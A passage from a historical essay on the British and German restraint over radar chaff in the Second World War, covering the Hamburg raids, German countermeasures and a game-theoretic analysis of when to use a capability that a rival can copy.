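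The January 1943 report from Werneuchen shows that a partial solution was close. It suggested investigating a technique developed by Professor H. G. Müller that used the Doppler effect. When a radio wave bounces off an approaching object, it comes back at a slightly higher frequency, and the increase is twice the object's speed divided by the wavelength. For a bomber flying straight towards a Würzburg at 200 miles an hour, or 89 metres a second, the increase is about 330 cycles a second (2 × 89 ÷ 0.536). For strips drifting towards the radar on a 20-mile-an-hour wind, it is only about 33. A radar that can measure this difference can separate a bomber from the cloud of strips around it, unless the bomber is crossing the beam at right angles and so getting neither nearer nor farther away.

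CDV&T infers that the technique more or less existed by the beginning of 1943. The principle was certainly familiar. Hepcke describes Darmstadt, a radar Telefunken built in 1936, as using the Doppler effect, and the first Würzburg was an improved version of Darmstadt.

Even so, the gun batteries had no working remedy when the RAF attacked Hamburg, more than six months after the report. On 27 July 1943 Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who was in charge of Luftwaffe equipment, ordered Plendl's office to free the Würzburg from interference. Engineers demonstrated a Doppler device two weeks later. By the end of 1943, according to a report by Plendl that Flachowsky cites, German technicians had fitted 1,500 radars with a second device, which used the flicker that an aircraft's propellers produce in its echo. Plendl wrote that the work had taken four months, from research to refitting.

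If the air ministry had treated the problem as equally urgent in January, the first modified radars might have reached the batteries in the spring, though probably later, because Plendl could claim priority over almost any other project only after Hamburg. The devices were also makeshift, and Flachowsky judges that neither gave adequate protection. They would have made Window less effective over Hamburg, but not useless.

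The ban was only one cause of the delay. Plendl complained that when he took over, German research in the field had about a tenth of the capacity of the Allies' and was divided among roughly a hundred laboratories. They were short of specialists, and different customers gave them overlapping tasks without consulting one another. Plendl lost his post in December 1943, so he had reason to make the situation he inherited sound bad. But others had also recognised the problem. Göring had created Plendl's office in November 1942 to bring the research together, and a separate programme had recalled 1,500 radio technicians from the front.

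In February 1943 German engineers also recovered a British radar from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam and found that it used a wavelength of 9 centimetres. This was a shock, because German industry had largely abandoned such short wavelengths. A new working group brought together the armed forces, industry and scientists to study the set and find ways to counter it, and Plendl's office took part from the beginning. It must have been hard for people who had never seen chaff in use to give it as much attention as an enemy radar they could take apart.

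Secrecy therefore seems to have caused most of the delay before October 1942, and the organisation of German research much of the delay after it. The two problems also made each other worse. A few trusted people in a single large laboratory could have worked on chaff in secret, but the specialists were spread over a hundred laboratories, so a ban on discussion meant that engineers with different parts of the answer might never meet.

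German engineers were freer to prepare for electronic jamming. After the Bruneval raid, the Germans had to assume that the RAF could build a jammer for the Würzburg. In September 1942 they began converting their radars so that operators could change frequency. According to Hepcke, the Würzburg could then work at wavelengths between 54 and 61 centimetres. This would help against a jammer tuned to a single frequency, but it was little use against chaff, because an aircraft could cover the whole range by dropping a mixture of strips between 27 and 31 centimetres long.

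The conversion could not help the night fighters, whose Lichtenstein radar was almost impossible to retune. CDV&T's *Some Aspects of German Airborne Radar Technology, 1942 to 1945* (2006) explains that a brass ring inside the set fed its four groups of aerials, and the distance around the ring had to equal one wavelength, 61 centimetres. Engineers would have had to rebuild this part to change the wavelength. The Luftwaffe expected the Allies to jam the Lichtenstein eventually, so it rushed through a replacement, the SN2, which entered service in the second half of 1943.

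The SN2 first worked at wavelengths of about 3.3 to 3.5 metres, more than five times as long as the Lichtenstein's, so the 27-centimetre strips had little effect on it. German engineers had developed some protection against Window while preparing for a different kind of attack that they were allowed to discuss.

Britain used its own period of restraint better in this respect. It neglected the production of Window, but it did not forbid its defenders to study it. While Bomber Command waited to use Window, scientists studied the threat to British radar and Fighter Command kept replacing its vulnerable sets.

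### Was each side holding back from fear of the other?

Britain could have used chaff from April 1942, though by the following spring it would have needed new supplies first. It is less clear that Germany could have. German engineers understood the principle and knew the British wavelengths, but there is no sign that Germany had a stock of strips, and a government that had banned work on chaff is unlikely to have stockpiled it. German bombers first dropped it on the night of 7 October 1943, almost eleven weeks after Hamburg, which suggests that the Luftwaffe had to start production almost from nothing. Unlike Germany, which had stopped chaff from being developed, Britain was, at least at first, holding back a weapon it already had.

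Fear influenced both governments, but their fears were not quite the same. According to both Hepcke and Scherzer, the Germans worried that the British would find out about chaff. The British at first had the same worry about the Germans, but after October 1942 those who still wanted to wait, such as Douglas, worried that the Germans would use chaff, which they already understood. Only fear of the other side using chaff can produce mutual restraint in the strict sense. Even in Britain that fear was not the only reason for delay, since Bomber Command itself did not ask for Window at the November meeting.

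The two governments also differed in what they knew about each other. Jones's section apparently learned of the German fear from the message in December 1942. The message is valuable evidence because it dates from the war and supports what Scherzer said later. From then on, Britain had grounds to think that German restraint came from fear. If Douglas and the others who wanted to wait knew of the message, they could reasonably hope that the Luftwaffe would keep holding back as long as Bomber Command did.

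There is no comparable evidence that Germany knew why Britain was waiting. The German orders of late 1942 suggest that it did not, since officials who believed the British were too frightened to use chaff would have had little reason to demand immediate countermeasures. They seem to have thought that an attack might come at any time.

Accounts also differ on how long the standoff lasted. The British official history of the bombing campaign puts the delay at about sixteen months, while popular accounts usually give a year or a little more. The official figure would fit a start in March 1942, when Hepcke says the British carried out their tests, rather than in late April, when the Chiefs of Staff gave their approval. All these figures measure how long Britain waited. If a standoff requires at least one side to know that the other is holding back out of fear, this one began no earlier than December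 1942 and lasted about seven months.

### A bargain, two fears or too few bombers

The evidence does not show that Britain and Germany had a tacit bargain in which each withheld chaff as long as the other did. Such a bargain would have required each side to know that the other could use chaff and that the other's restraint depended on its own. Britain came close to knowing this in the last seven months of restraint, but no one has shown that Germany ever did. The two sides exchanged no messages about it, and the British tried to tell the Germans only that Window did not work.

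A bargain to withhold chaff would also have been strangely narrow, because both sides were interfering with each other's radar in other ways. Hepcke describes a German jammer on the Channel coast that put the British early-warning stations out of action for a time in July 1940. The same month, a Dr Owczarek proposed transmitters that would answer each British pulse with several groups of false ones, so that the operator would see a formation of aircraft that did not exist. The Luftwaffe used this equipment in February 1942 to help the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* through the Channel. Its purpose was close to that of chaff, but using it from the French coast did not leave samples in England for the British to find.

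The evidence fits better with two separate fears that happened to produce the same behaviour. German leaders feared giving the British the idea of chaff, and then banned their own engineers from working on it. British leaders at first feared giving the Germans the idea, and later feared provoking them. This would explain why German officials were asking for defences while the RAF was still holding back. It would also explain why the restraint ended without warning, as soon as enough people in London had changed their minds. Germany had no part in that decision and no threat that might have prevented it, because the British had already allowed for German use of chaff and decided they could bear it.

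The Luftwaffe may have held back partly because it had too few bombers to gain much from chaff. That cannot explain the original ban if Scherzer was right about its date, because in the winter of 1940 the Luftwaffe was sending hundreds of bombers to Britain in a night. Chaff might not have saved many of them, because British night defences were still poor, but a commander who merely thought chaff of little use would have had no need to stop people from talking about it.

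The shortage of bombers is more convincing as a reason why nobody reversed the ban later. Even when chaff worked, it could do little for the small bomber force Germany had left by the spring of 1943. Ghostbombers, a website on Luftwaffe operations, cites a German report from February 1944 that chaff had confused the defences over London. According to the report, British night fighters had chased one another and searchlights had lowered their beams, though anti-aircraft fire was still accurate. Yet RAF reports describe many of the same raids as haphazard.

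Either fear or weakness would have led Göring not to use chaff in 1943, so we can't tell from his inaction which mattered more. If both sides used chaff, the Luftwaffe could hope to protect a few dozen bombers over England, while the RAF could protect as many as 800 over Germany.

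## Hamburg and what copying did afterwards

On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers began dropping Window over the North Sea at longitude 7 degrees 30 minutes east. In each aircraft, one man crouched over the flare chute and pushed out a bundle by hand every minute, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007). He continued over Hamburg and most of the way back across the German coast. O'Dell puts the total at 92 million strips from 746 aircraft, enough to imitate a force of 11,000 bombers.

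The strips barely affected the Freya radars, which detected the bombers more than an hour before they arrived, but disrupted the Würzburg radars that took over from them. One operator quoted by O'Dell saw "an indecipherable jumble of echo points", and a controller told his pilots that there were "too many hostiles" for him to direct them. The RAF had left its Tinsel jammers off that night so that it could hear the German radio traffic through British listeners, who reported panic and anger in the controllers' voices. The fighters' Lichtenstein radar also showed targets everywhere. Over the city, searchlights that normally followed a radar-aimed master light moved at random.

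Bomber Command lost 12 of its 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent, and another 31 came back damaged. *The road to Berlin, July-November 1943*, a chapter of the British official history of the bombing campaign, attributes five or six of the losses to night fighters and about as many to anti-aircraft guns. The damaged aircraft included two Lancasters that collided over England and three bombers hit by incendiaries from friendly aircraft above them.

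Air Ministry staff immediately tried to work out how many aircraft Window had saved. They compared the 1.5 per cent loss rate with an average of 6.1 per cent for the last six heavy attacks on Hamburg, and told Portal that Window had saved 78 aircraft. This looks like a mistake. At 6.1 per cent Bomber Command would have lost 48 aircraft, so the saving was about 36. The staff also claimed 49 aircraft saved over Essen the following night, where their own percentages give about 14.

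### Four raids on one city

The first raid killed about 1,500 people in Hamburg. The damage was not exceptional compared with that from raids on the Ruhr, but Harris sent his bombers back three times in the next nine nights, and American bombers attacked twice by day.

On 27 July Bomber Command sent 787 aircraft, and 722 crews reported attacking the city. The weather was hot and dry, and their bombs fell in a much tighter group. About halfway through the raid, the separate fires began to join. The heat drew in air from all sides with the force of a storm. The RAF had not expected this in a city of brick buildings and waterways. Most of the victims suffocated while sheltering in basements, and others died in the burning streets. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the official death toll as about 42,000. Half of the dead were women, and 8,000 were children. More than a million people left the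 city.

The official historians argue that chaff allowed Bomber Command to keep attacking one city without the losses that repetition usually brought, and the figures support them. Chaff did not cause the firestorm, which depended on the weather and on how closely the bombs fell. Hamburg was also unusually easy to find, because its river and the nearby coast showed up clearly on H2S, the radar that British bombers used to map the ground.

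| Night | Aircraft sent | Missing | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 791 | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| 27 July | 787 | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| 29 July | 777 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 2 August | 740 | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| All four | 3,095 | 2.8% | 5.6% |

In five attacks on Essen earlier in the year, Bomber Command had lost 4.5 per cent of its aircraft, and another 15.4 per cent had come back damaged. Essen had stronger defences than Hamburg, so chaff probably does not explain the whole difference.

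The RAF lost only 17 aircraft on 27 July, but after that the loss rate climbed quickly. Some increase was to be expected on any target the RAF attacked repeatedly, since the Germans could gather their defences there. On the last night the bombers also flew through violent thunderstorms, and about half the crews did not claim to have reached Hamburg. But the Germans were also clearly recovering. On 29 July their night fighters probably made nearly a hundred interceptions.

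### The effect by November

Bomber Command's results over a longer period were less impressive. It made 33 major attacks on Germany between 24 July and 18 November 1943. The table compares them with the Battle of the Ruhr, which ended just before Window came into use. The last row leaves out the four Hamburg raids to show the results after the surprise had worn off.

| Period | Sorties | Missing | Damaged |
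|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Ruhr | 18,506 | 872 (4.7%) | 2,126 (11.5%) |
| July to November 1943 | 17,021 | 695 (4.1%) | 1,123 (6.6%) |
| The same, without Hamburg | 13,926 | 609 (4.4%) | 949 (6.8%) |

At the Ruhr loss rate, Bomber Command would have lost about 802 aircraft in the second period, 107 more than it did. Excluding Hamburg, the loss rate was only about a third of a percentage point below the Ruhr rate. The fall in damage was much larger than the fall in losses, and it lasted better. Anti-aircraft guns caused most of the damage to bombers that got home, while fighters were more likely to destroy a bomber outright. This suggests that chaff kept hampering the guns after the fighters had found ways around it.

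*The road to Berlin* warns against reading too much into the comparison. After Hamburg the RAF spread its attacks over more cities, many of which had fewer guns than the Ruhr, and this would have reduced losses and especially damage even without chaff. But many of the targets were also deeper in Germany, and the longer flights gave night fighters more time to attack, which should have increased losses.

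Lancasters also made up a growing share of the force, and they survived better than the older types. In one attack on Berlin in August, Bomber Command lost 5.4 per cent of its Lancasters, 8.8 per cent of its Halifaxes and 12.9 per cent of its Stirlings. Some of the improvement credited to chaff therefore probably came from better aircraft.

The best evidence that chaff was still helping comes from losses among bombers outside its protection. Mosquitoes flew alone or in small numbers, away from the cloud of strips, and their loss rate rose after July while the main force's fell. The sample is small, with only 13 aircraft lost in 819 independent sorties, but it fits the historians' view that the main force's losses would also have risen without chaff. At Remscheid on 30 July, a group of Stirlings also probably lost the protection of the strips after falling behind schedule, and eight of the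 87 were shot down.

The Air Staff had forecast that Window would cut losses by 1.7 per cent of sorties. That forecast is right only if Bomber Command would have lost aircraft on about 5.8 per cent of sorties without Window. This is possible, given how fast the German night-fighter force was growing, but nobody can show it from these figures.

### How the German defences adapted

The Germans did not recognise what was happening until the attack on Essen on 25 July, the night after the first strips fell. Two nights later they had a partial answer that needed no new equipment. Their controllers stopped trying to guide each fighter to a particular bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the height and course of the whole bomber stream, leaving the pilots to find targets by eye.

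This worked because chaff hid the individual bombers but showed roughly where the group was. The commentary also removed the limit of one fighter to each Himmelbett station, since any number of pilots could listen to a broadcast and follow the bombers across Germany instead of circling near one station. The RAF pushed the Luftwaffe towards a better system by making Himmelbett useless. The Luftwaffe replaced Kammhuber, who had built Himmelbett, before the end of the year.

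The Luftwaffe had already tried another tactic, later known as Wilde Sau ("wild boar"), that did not need radar to find individual bombers. In June 1943 Major Hajo Herrmann had proposed sending single-engined day fighters over cities at night to attack bombers in the light of searchlights and fires. Anti-aircraft gunners would limit the height of their fire to avoid hitting the fighters. Herrmann's pilots tried the method over Cologne on 3 July, three weeks before Hamburg, and claimed 12 of the 30 bombers shot down. Chaff could do little against it, and the Luftwaffe expanded it quickly after Hamburg.

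Crews trained in the old method also used the new one. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, from the Canadian official history, quotes a German radar operator who flew over Berlin on 23 August. His crew saw about twenty bombers in a short time, silhouetted against the fires, and shot down two. "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night," he said, though he disliked being mixed up with so many other aircraft. Eight nights later, German aircraft dropped bright white flares from above the bombers to light them up.

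Wilde Sau was dangerous for its pilots, who flew aircraft with no equipment for landing blind. One recalled in O'Dell that anyone who could not find a hole in the clouds had to bale out. Accidents multiplied as the autumn weather worsened, and the Luftwaffe gave up the method in the spring of 1944.

A related tactic, Zahme Sau ("tame boar"), lasted longer. Twin-engined night fighters used the running commentary to join the bomber stream and attack it all along its route. The Luftwaffe first used the tactic on a large scale on 17 August, when Bomber Command attacked the rocket research station at Peenemünde and lost 40 of 597 aircraft. The commentary that night named Kiel, Berlin, Rostock, Swinemünde and Stettin in turn as the target, and most of the fighters found the bombers only towards the end of the raid. But the moon was bright, and the fighters that reached the bombers probably caused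 more than half of the losses.

The RAF then drowned out the controllers' commentary with engine noise, and German speakers in England broadcast false orders to the fighters. The Luftwaffe resorted to a forces' radio station, on which a waltz meant Munich and jazz meant Berlin, until the British jammed that as well. These measures sometimes worked very well. When the RAF introduced a new airborne jammer in a raid on Stuttgart in October, and sent a convincing diversion, it lost only 1.2 per cent of its aircraft. But it is hard to say how much chaff contributed to any of the results at this stage.

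### Filters and new wavelengths

German engineers meanwhile tried to make radar work through the strips. On 10 August they demonstrated a Doppler device called Würzlaus. On 11 September, according to the timetable summarised by CDV&amp;T, they showed an improved version and a second device, Nürnberg, which let an operator listen for the effect of propellers on an echo.

A Doppler filter can remove a bomber along with the chaff when the bomber is flying across the radar beam. One German filter, probably the best, accepted only echoes whose frequency had shifted by between 200 and 700 cycles a second. A bomber heading straight for the radar at 200 miles an hour produced a shift of about 330, so its echo passed the filter. If its course was 53 degrees away from the beam, the shift dropped to 200 (330 × cos 53°), and at wider angles the filter removed it. A gun crew could therefore lose an aircraft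 just as it passed to one side of them.

The night fighters countered chaff with the SN-2 radar, which most of them carried by early 1944, as O'Dell reports. They also began to use receivers that picked up signals from the bombers. One of these, Naxos, entered use in November 1943 and could detect the bombers' H2S radar from up to 60 miles away. Chaff could not hide a bomber from these receivers because they detected the bomber's own transmissions.

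### How long the advantage lasted

Chaff greatly reduced Bomber Command's losses for about a week. By the fourth Hamburg raid, nine nights after the first, the loss rate was back to 4 per cent. In three attacks on Berlin between 23 August and 3 September, the RAF lost 123 bombers, or 7.2 per cent of those it sent, at least 80 of them to night fighters. Berlin was far away and heavily defended, so this does not mean that chaff had stopped working. But a month after Hamburg, chaff could not keep losses over the most important target at a level Bomber Command could sustain.

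Losses rose over the winter. O'Dell puts the average over Germany at 4.1 per cent in November, 4.4 per cent in December and 6.3 per cent in January. On 30 March 1944 the RAF lost 95 of 795 aircraft on the way to and from Nuremberg, its highest loss of the war. By then it had stopped sending Stirlings and the older Halifaxes over Germany.

Chaff stayed useful against the guns for much longer. The Germans doubled their heavy anti-aircraft batteries, yet the number of bombers that guns shot down barely increased in late 1943. On the night of 24 March 1944, very strong winds scattered both the bombers and their strips. The RAF lost 72 aircraft, and radar-guided guns were thought to have destroyed 50 of them, although on most nights that winter fighters had shot down far more bombers than the guns. The wind also broke up the stream and probably blew some crews over defences they had meant to avoid,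 so the lack of chaff was not the only reason for the losses. Even so, the losses suggest that eight months after Hamburg, chaff was still keeping many German guns from aiming properly.

The RAF was ready to take advantage of the first nine nights, and it made six major attacks, including raids on Essen and Remscheid, before the Germans had settled on a response. A smaller force, or one that had started with a few trial raids, would still have revealed chaff to the Germans but gained much less from it.

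### The retaliation Britain had feared

By most accounts, German bombers first dropped chaff over England on the night of 7 October 1943, although some date this to only six weeks after Hamburg. *The Dwindling Threat* dates it only to the autumn, and says it had no decisive influence on the British defences.

The later date makes the British decision to wait for the invasion of Sicily look more sensible. If Bomber Command had started using chaff on 1 May, as Portal's conference recommended, and the Luftwaffe had again needed 75 days, German crews would have been ready on 15 July, five days after the landings, when ships were still crowded off the beaches. The risk was real, though the calculation is speculative and the Luftwaffe might well have sent its first strips to units bombing England rather than to the Mediterranean.

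The attack that came closest to what the Chiefs of Staff had feared took place on 2 December 1943 at Bari, a port in southern Italy full of Allied ships. Ghost Bombers reports that the Germans sent 105 aircraft and lost only two. The US Navy history *Naval Armed Guard at Bari, Italy* (1946) ranks the raid among the war's most disastrous bombing attacks on Allied ships.

Three German aircraft came in low, ahead of the rest, and began to drop chaff just after British radar had detected them about 40 kilometres from the harbour. The radar crews could not plot a track. Electrical interference had produced similar echoes earlier, and British bombers were returning through the area, so the controllers classed the contact as doubtful at 19.17 and changed it to hostile only eight minutes later. The gunners had guessed what was happening and gone on alert at 19.20, but the Royal Navy normally waited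 until radar had plotted at least three hostile aircraft within 40 miles, and the chaff made it impossible to count them. The port was still lit up when the bombers arrived, and the company assigned to hide it with smoke apparently received no order.

How much chaff contributed is disputed. The morning after the raid, an RAF air commodore named Cross signalled that it had put control "practically out of action". But Ghost Bombers says elsewhere that the radio unit directing the night fighters was not severely affected, although one crew chased several echoes that turned out to be chaff. Gun-laying radar also kept working fairly well. A telephone line that should have carried the warning had failed. Cross soon blamed the damage mainly on the crowding of the ships, after one hit on an ammunition ship had affected four others. He was arguing with the Navy about responsibility and had an interest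 in defending the RAF, but the ships were in fact crowded. Chaff probably deprived the port of a few minutes of warning, which mattered so much because the port's other arrangements were poor.

To remedy this, the Navy's local admiral ordered his ships and smoke crews to react to any unconfirmed report of chaff without waiting for a count.

### London, early 1944

In January 1944 the Luftwaffe began its largest series of raids on England since 1941. Hitler wanted revenge for the bombing of German cities, and according to Memorial Flight Club's *Operation Steinbock* the German command was also worried about civilian morale. Chaff gave the crews some protection, but there is no sign that having it led to the decision to attack.

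Ghost Bombers describes German crews dropping 1,000 strips every 30 seconds from 50 kilometres off the English coast, and every five seconds over the target. By Jones's rule, each 80-centimetre strip should have reflected nearly nine times as much as a 27-centimetre British one, so the Germans needed fewer to imitate a bomber. German guidelines from later that year equated ten long strips or fifty medium ones with a Heinkel 111, so a bundle of 1,000 should have looked like between 20 and 100 aircraft.

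Strips of 80 centimetres suited radars with wavelengths of around 1.6 metres, close to those of Chain Home Low and the older British night fighters. That may explain the confusion among British night fighters described in the German report of February 1944. According to the same report, the guns were still accurate. The strips were a poor match for the newer 9-centimetre sets, which Britain had been installing while it held Window back.

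Better strips would not have solved the Luftwaffe's larger problem of finding its targets. On 25 July 1943, the night after Window was first used, about fifty German crews set out for Hull with 70 tons of bombs, and no bombs hit the city. A lecturer at the Luftwaffe staff college put the average life of a bomber crew over Britain at between 13 and 18 sorties, and a crew needed roughly a third of those to gain any experience. The special unit meant to mark targets for the other crews marked them badly. British bombers had H2S and radio beams to guide them, so Window protected crews who could often reach the right city. German crews who got through behind their own chaff in early 1944 were still liable to miss London.

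## When it pays to hold back something a rival can copy

Britain held Window back for well over a year, and when German bombers replied with chaff they did little damage over England. Whether the delay was a mistake depends on what people knew at the time, and nobody in London in 1942 could be sure what the Luftwaffe would do with chaff. Political scientists have worked out when to use a surprise that will work less well the second time, and game theorists have worked out when two rivals can restrain each other by threatening to retaliate. Neither theory quite covers copying, which worried the British most, but it can be added.

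### Waiting for a high roll

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) compared deciding when to use a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon to a game of dice. Each can surprise an enemy, but using it usually risks giving the secret away. A double agent who has sent true reports for years can tell one important lie, and after that the enemy will probably stop believing him. His controllers have to decide whether today's occasion is important enough.

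Axelrod's figures fit a game in which each roll of the die costs $3.50 and the player wins $3 for every spot on the roll he accepts. A player who accepts any roll averages $7. If he waits for a three or higher, he averages $8.25, the best he can do. If he waits for a six, he loses $3 on average because he pays for too many rolls.

In this game the cost of waiting is money. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, replaced it with the risk that the capability stops working before its owner has used it. They had in mind flaws in computer software that an attacker has found and the target has not. The attacker can break in today, or keep the flaw for a more important day and hope that nobody repairs it in the meantime. Their model, published in 2014, has five main terms:

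- The stakes are what the owner stands to gain by using the capability now. The owner knows today's stakes, but for the future knows only how likely different stakes are.
- The threshold is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner will use the capability.
- Persistence is the probability that the capability will still work next period if the owner does not use it now.
- Stealth is the probability that it will still work next period if the owner does use it now.
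- The discount rate is the value today of a gain of 1 a year from now. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9.

Stealth has an unusual meaning here. A capability has high stealth even if the enemy notices an attack, as long as the enemy cannot prevent the next one.

Write p for persistence, s for stealth and w for the discount rate. Let f be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in any one year, and G the average gain when they do. If they reach it, the owner collects G and has a chance s of keeping a capability worth V next year. If they do not, the owner collects nothing and has a chance p of keeping it. So

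V = f(G + wsV) + (1 − f)wpV,

and solving for V gives

V = fG ÷ [1 − wp + fw(p − s)].

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the stakes each year equal the roll of a six-sided die, and using the capability halves its chance of surviving the year. The table shows the capability's value under different policies, and the last column shows the best policy for each level of persistence.

| Persistence | Use on any roll | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 or more | Only on 6 | Best policy |
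|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.52 | 3.19 | 2.68 | 1.98 | 1.09 | Use at once |
| 0.5 | 4.52 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 3.77 | 2.93 | 1.70 | Any roll, or 2 or more |
| 0.8 | 5.47 | 5.75 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 4.58 | 2.94 | Wait for 3 or more |
| 1.0 | 6.36 | 7.02 | 7.50 | 7.69 | 7.33 | 5.71 | Wait for 4 or more |

In the last row, the figure for an owner who waits for a 4 or more is 2.5 divided by 0.325, or 7.69. The top of the fraction is the one-half chance of a 4 or more times the average gain of 5. The bottom is 1 − 0.9 + (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5).

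Low persistence favors early use, because the capability will probably be gone next year whether or not its owner uses it. Using it now lowers the chance of still having it next year by p − s, so it is worth using whenever the stakes are higher than w(p − s)V. With a persistence of 1.0, this threshold is 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.69, or about 3.5, so the owner should pass up a roll of 3 and accept a 4. With a persistence of 0.1, the threshold is less than 0.2, so even a roll of 1 is high enough.

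High stealth also favours early use, because the owner has no reason to leave a capability idle if using it does not shorten its life. Rare but very large stakes favour waiting. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an owner with a persistence of 1.0 should wait for a 16 or a 32.

These quantities are hard to estimate for real capabilities. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study of flaws in two web browsers, in which other people independently found only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws over three years. That would put persistence close to 1.0. But an attack may need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the program that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, relied on four. If each had an 80 per cent chance of remaining open for a year, there was only a 41 per cent chance that all four would. The attackers had reason to hurry, and they designed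 the program so carefully that it escaped detection for 17 months.

Axelrod and Iliev give China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 as an example of impatience. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports of these minerals, which electronics manufacturers need, and could have expected to keep that position for years. It cut off supplies after Japan detained the captain of a fishing trawler. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then invested in mines elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the cutoff for a more important dispute. They may have underestimated its stealth, meaning the chance that it would still work after being used, since importers still had trouble replacing Chinese rare earths when China restricted exports again in 2025.

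### Was Window worth saving?

Window had low stealth against night fighters, meaning it was unlikely to stay effective once used. Bomber Command's loss rate was back to 4 per cent nine nights after the first strips fell. Window's stealth was much higher against anti-aircraft guns.

Persistence is harder to judge. It turned out to be high, because the German ban on chaff research stopped engineers from preparing a defence. But the British could not rely on this. When they learned in October 1942 that the Germans understood the principle, they had good reason to lower their estimate, because a rival who already knows how something works may be building a defence against it.

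The stakes depended mostly on how many bombers Window would protect. Axelrod notes that a resource for deceiving tank crews is worth little in a battle fought mainly in the air, however important the battle. Window was likewise worth less to a small bomber force than to a large one. In the model, each year's stakes are a new roll of the same die, but the RAF in 1942 knew that its force was growing and that the stakes would probably be higher later. It therefore had a stronger reason to wait than it would have had in the model. Harris may have had a similar reason in mind in November 1942, when the main campaigning season was over.

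By March 1943, further waiting on these grounds is hard to defend. Bomber Command was sending hundreds of aircraft to the Ruhr night after night. The only obviously greater occasion ahead was the invasion of France, which was more than a year away, and the Germans might have found a defence by then. If surprise had been the only consideration, Bomber Command should have used Window as soon as it had enough strips of the right size.

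In the model, owners of a surprise save it for important occasions, so defenders learn little about what an enemy can do from his behaviour in ordinary times. Axelrod suggests that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions when the stakes are high. The Luftwaffe had seen many months of raids without chaff, which probably made it harder for officials who wanted countermeasures to get them.

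But the main British argument for delay was the fear, shared by Lord Cherwell and Sholto Douglas, that German bombers would use chaff over England, rather than a wish to save the surprise. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the worst that can happen to an owner who uses a capability is losing it, but in practice the target may also learn to use it. Soon after Stuxnet became public, Iran began its own cyber attacks on Saudi Arabia and the United States, one of which spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Axelrod and Iliev describe the Aramco attack but leave a model with two attackers to future research.

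### Adding the harm from copying

A simple rule, added here to Axelrod and Iliev's model for the chaff case, can take account of copying. Neither they nor the wartime planners stated this rule.

Suppose that using a capability brings its owner a gain G, and that the rival's use of the same thing would do the owner harm H. Let a be the chance that the rival uses it if the owner goes first, and b the chance that the rival uses it even if the owner holds back. An owner who uses the capability can expect G − aH. One who holds back can expect −bH. Using it is therefore better if

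G > (a − b)H.

The owner should use the capability if the gain is greater than the harm from the rival's use multiplied by how much the owner's use raises the chance of that harm. If the owner also cares about saving the capability for later, today's gain has to exceed the sum of that product and w(p − s)V.

Only the added chance that the rival will use the capability counts. If the rival is about to use it anyway, the owner has no reason to hold back. Once the British knew that the Germans understood chaff, Henry Tizard's case for using it implied that a was little higher than b. Douglas's case for waiting made sense if the Germans were holding back only until the British began, so that b was close to 0 and a close to 1. The rule shows how large the harm would have to be for the disagreement to matter, but it does not settle which of them was right about German intentions.

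Portal estimated that if both sides had used chaff from April to mid-July 1943, it might have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones. To get rough values for each side, we count each British bomber saved as a gain of 1 to Britain and a loss of 1 to Germany, whose defences would otherwise have destroyed it, and count German bombers the other way round. We also assume that chaff would have saved the same number of a side's bombers whether or not the enemy used it. The results, compared with neither side using chaff, are as follows.

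| | Germany holds back | Germany uses chaff |
|---|---|---|
| Britain holds back | Britain 0, Germany 0 | Britain −16, Germany +16 |
| Britain uses chaff | Britain +230, Germany −230 | Britain +214, Germany −214 |

By these figures, Britain did better if both sides used chaff than if neither did, and Germany did worse. The assumption least favourable to Britain is that the Germans would certainly use chaff if the British used it first, and would never use it otherwise. In that case a − b is 1, and Britain still gained 230 against a harm of 16. Holding chaff back would have made sense only if ministers considered each surviving German bomber more than fourteen times as important as a British one.

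The same rule leads to the opposite conclusion for Germany. Its gain from using chaff was 16 and the harm from British use was 230, so it should have used chaff only if doing so raised the chance of British use by less than 7 percentage points. The RAF would almost certainly have replied at once, so Germany did well to hold back as long as there was a fair chance that Britain would too.

That argument supports not dropping chaff over England, but not banning research at home, since a discreet trial in Germany was much less likely to lead the British to use chaff. The German authorities seem to have been as cautious about research as about use, though that much caution made sense only for use.

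### What the figures leave out

The calculation depends on counting each enemy bomber that gets home as a loss to the defender. If each government had cared only about its own crews, both would have gained from using chaff, Britain by 230 aircraft and Germany by 16. But each also had reason to care about the enemy bombers that survived, because they would return with more bombs.

The largest omission is the damage those bombs would have done in England. If the crews of the sixteen German bombers had then lasted 13 to 18 sorties, which a Luftwaffe lecturer gave as the average over Britain, they would have flown roughly 200 to 290 more sorties in all. With about 1.4 tons of bombs per sortie, the load carried by each of the fifty crews who set out for Hull in July 1943, they would have carried 300 to 400 tons over several months. At the loss rate of the Ruhr campaign, the 230 British bombers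 would have flown nearly 5,000 more sorties.

Herbert Morrison also feared that chaff might encourage the Luftwaffe to attack more often or help it hit something vital. The raid on Bari showed how much damage a single attack could do when the defenders lost a few minutes of warning. A planner who multiplies average harm by probability will underweight such disasters unless the average includes them.

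The delay for Sicily makes more sense in this light, because German chaff could have done exceptional harm for a few weeks. By the Chiefs of Staff's figures, waiting from 1 May to 15 July meant losing about 200 more bombers, or fewer if supplies were short. Suppose there was one chance in ten that earlier British use would put German chaff over the invasion fleet in time. The wait was then justified only if the resulting harm would have been at least as bad as losing 2,000 bombers. A few sunk ships would not have been that bad, but the failure of the landings might well have been, and the Chiefs of Staff had to take that possibility seriously.

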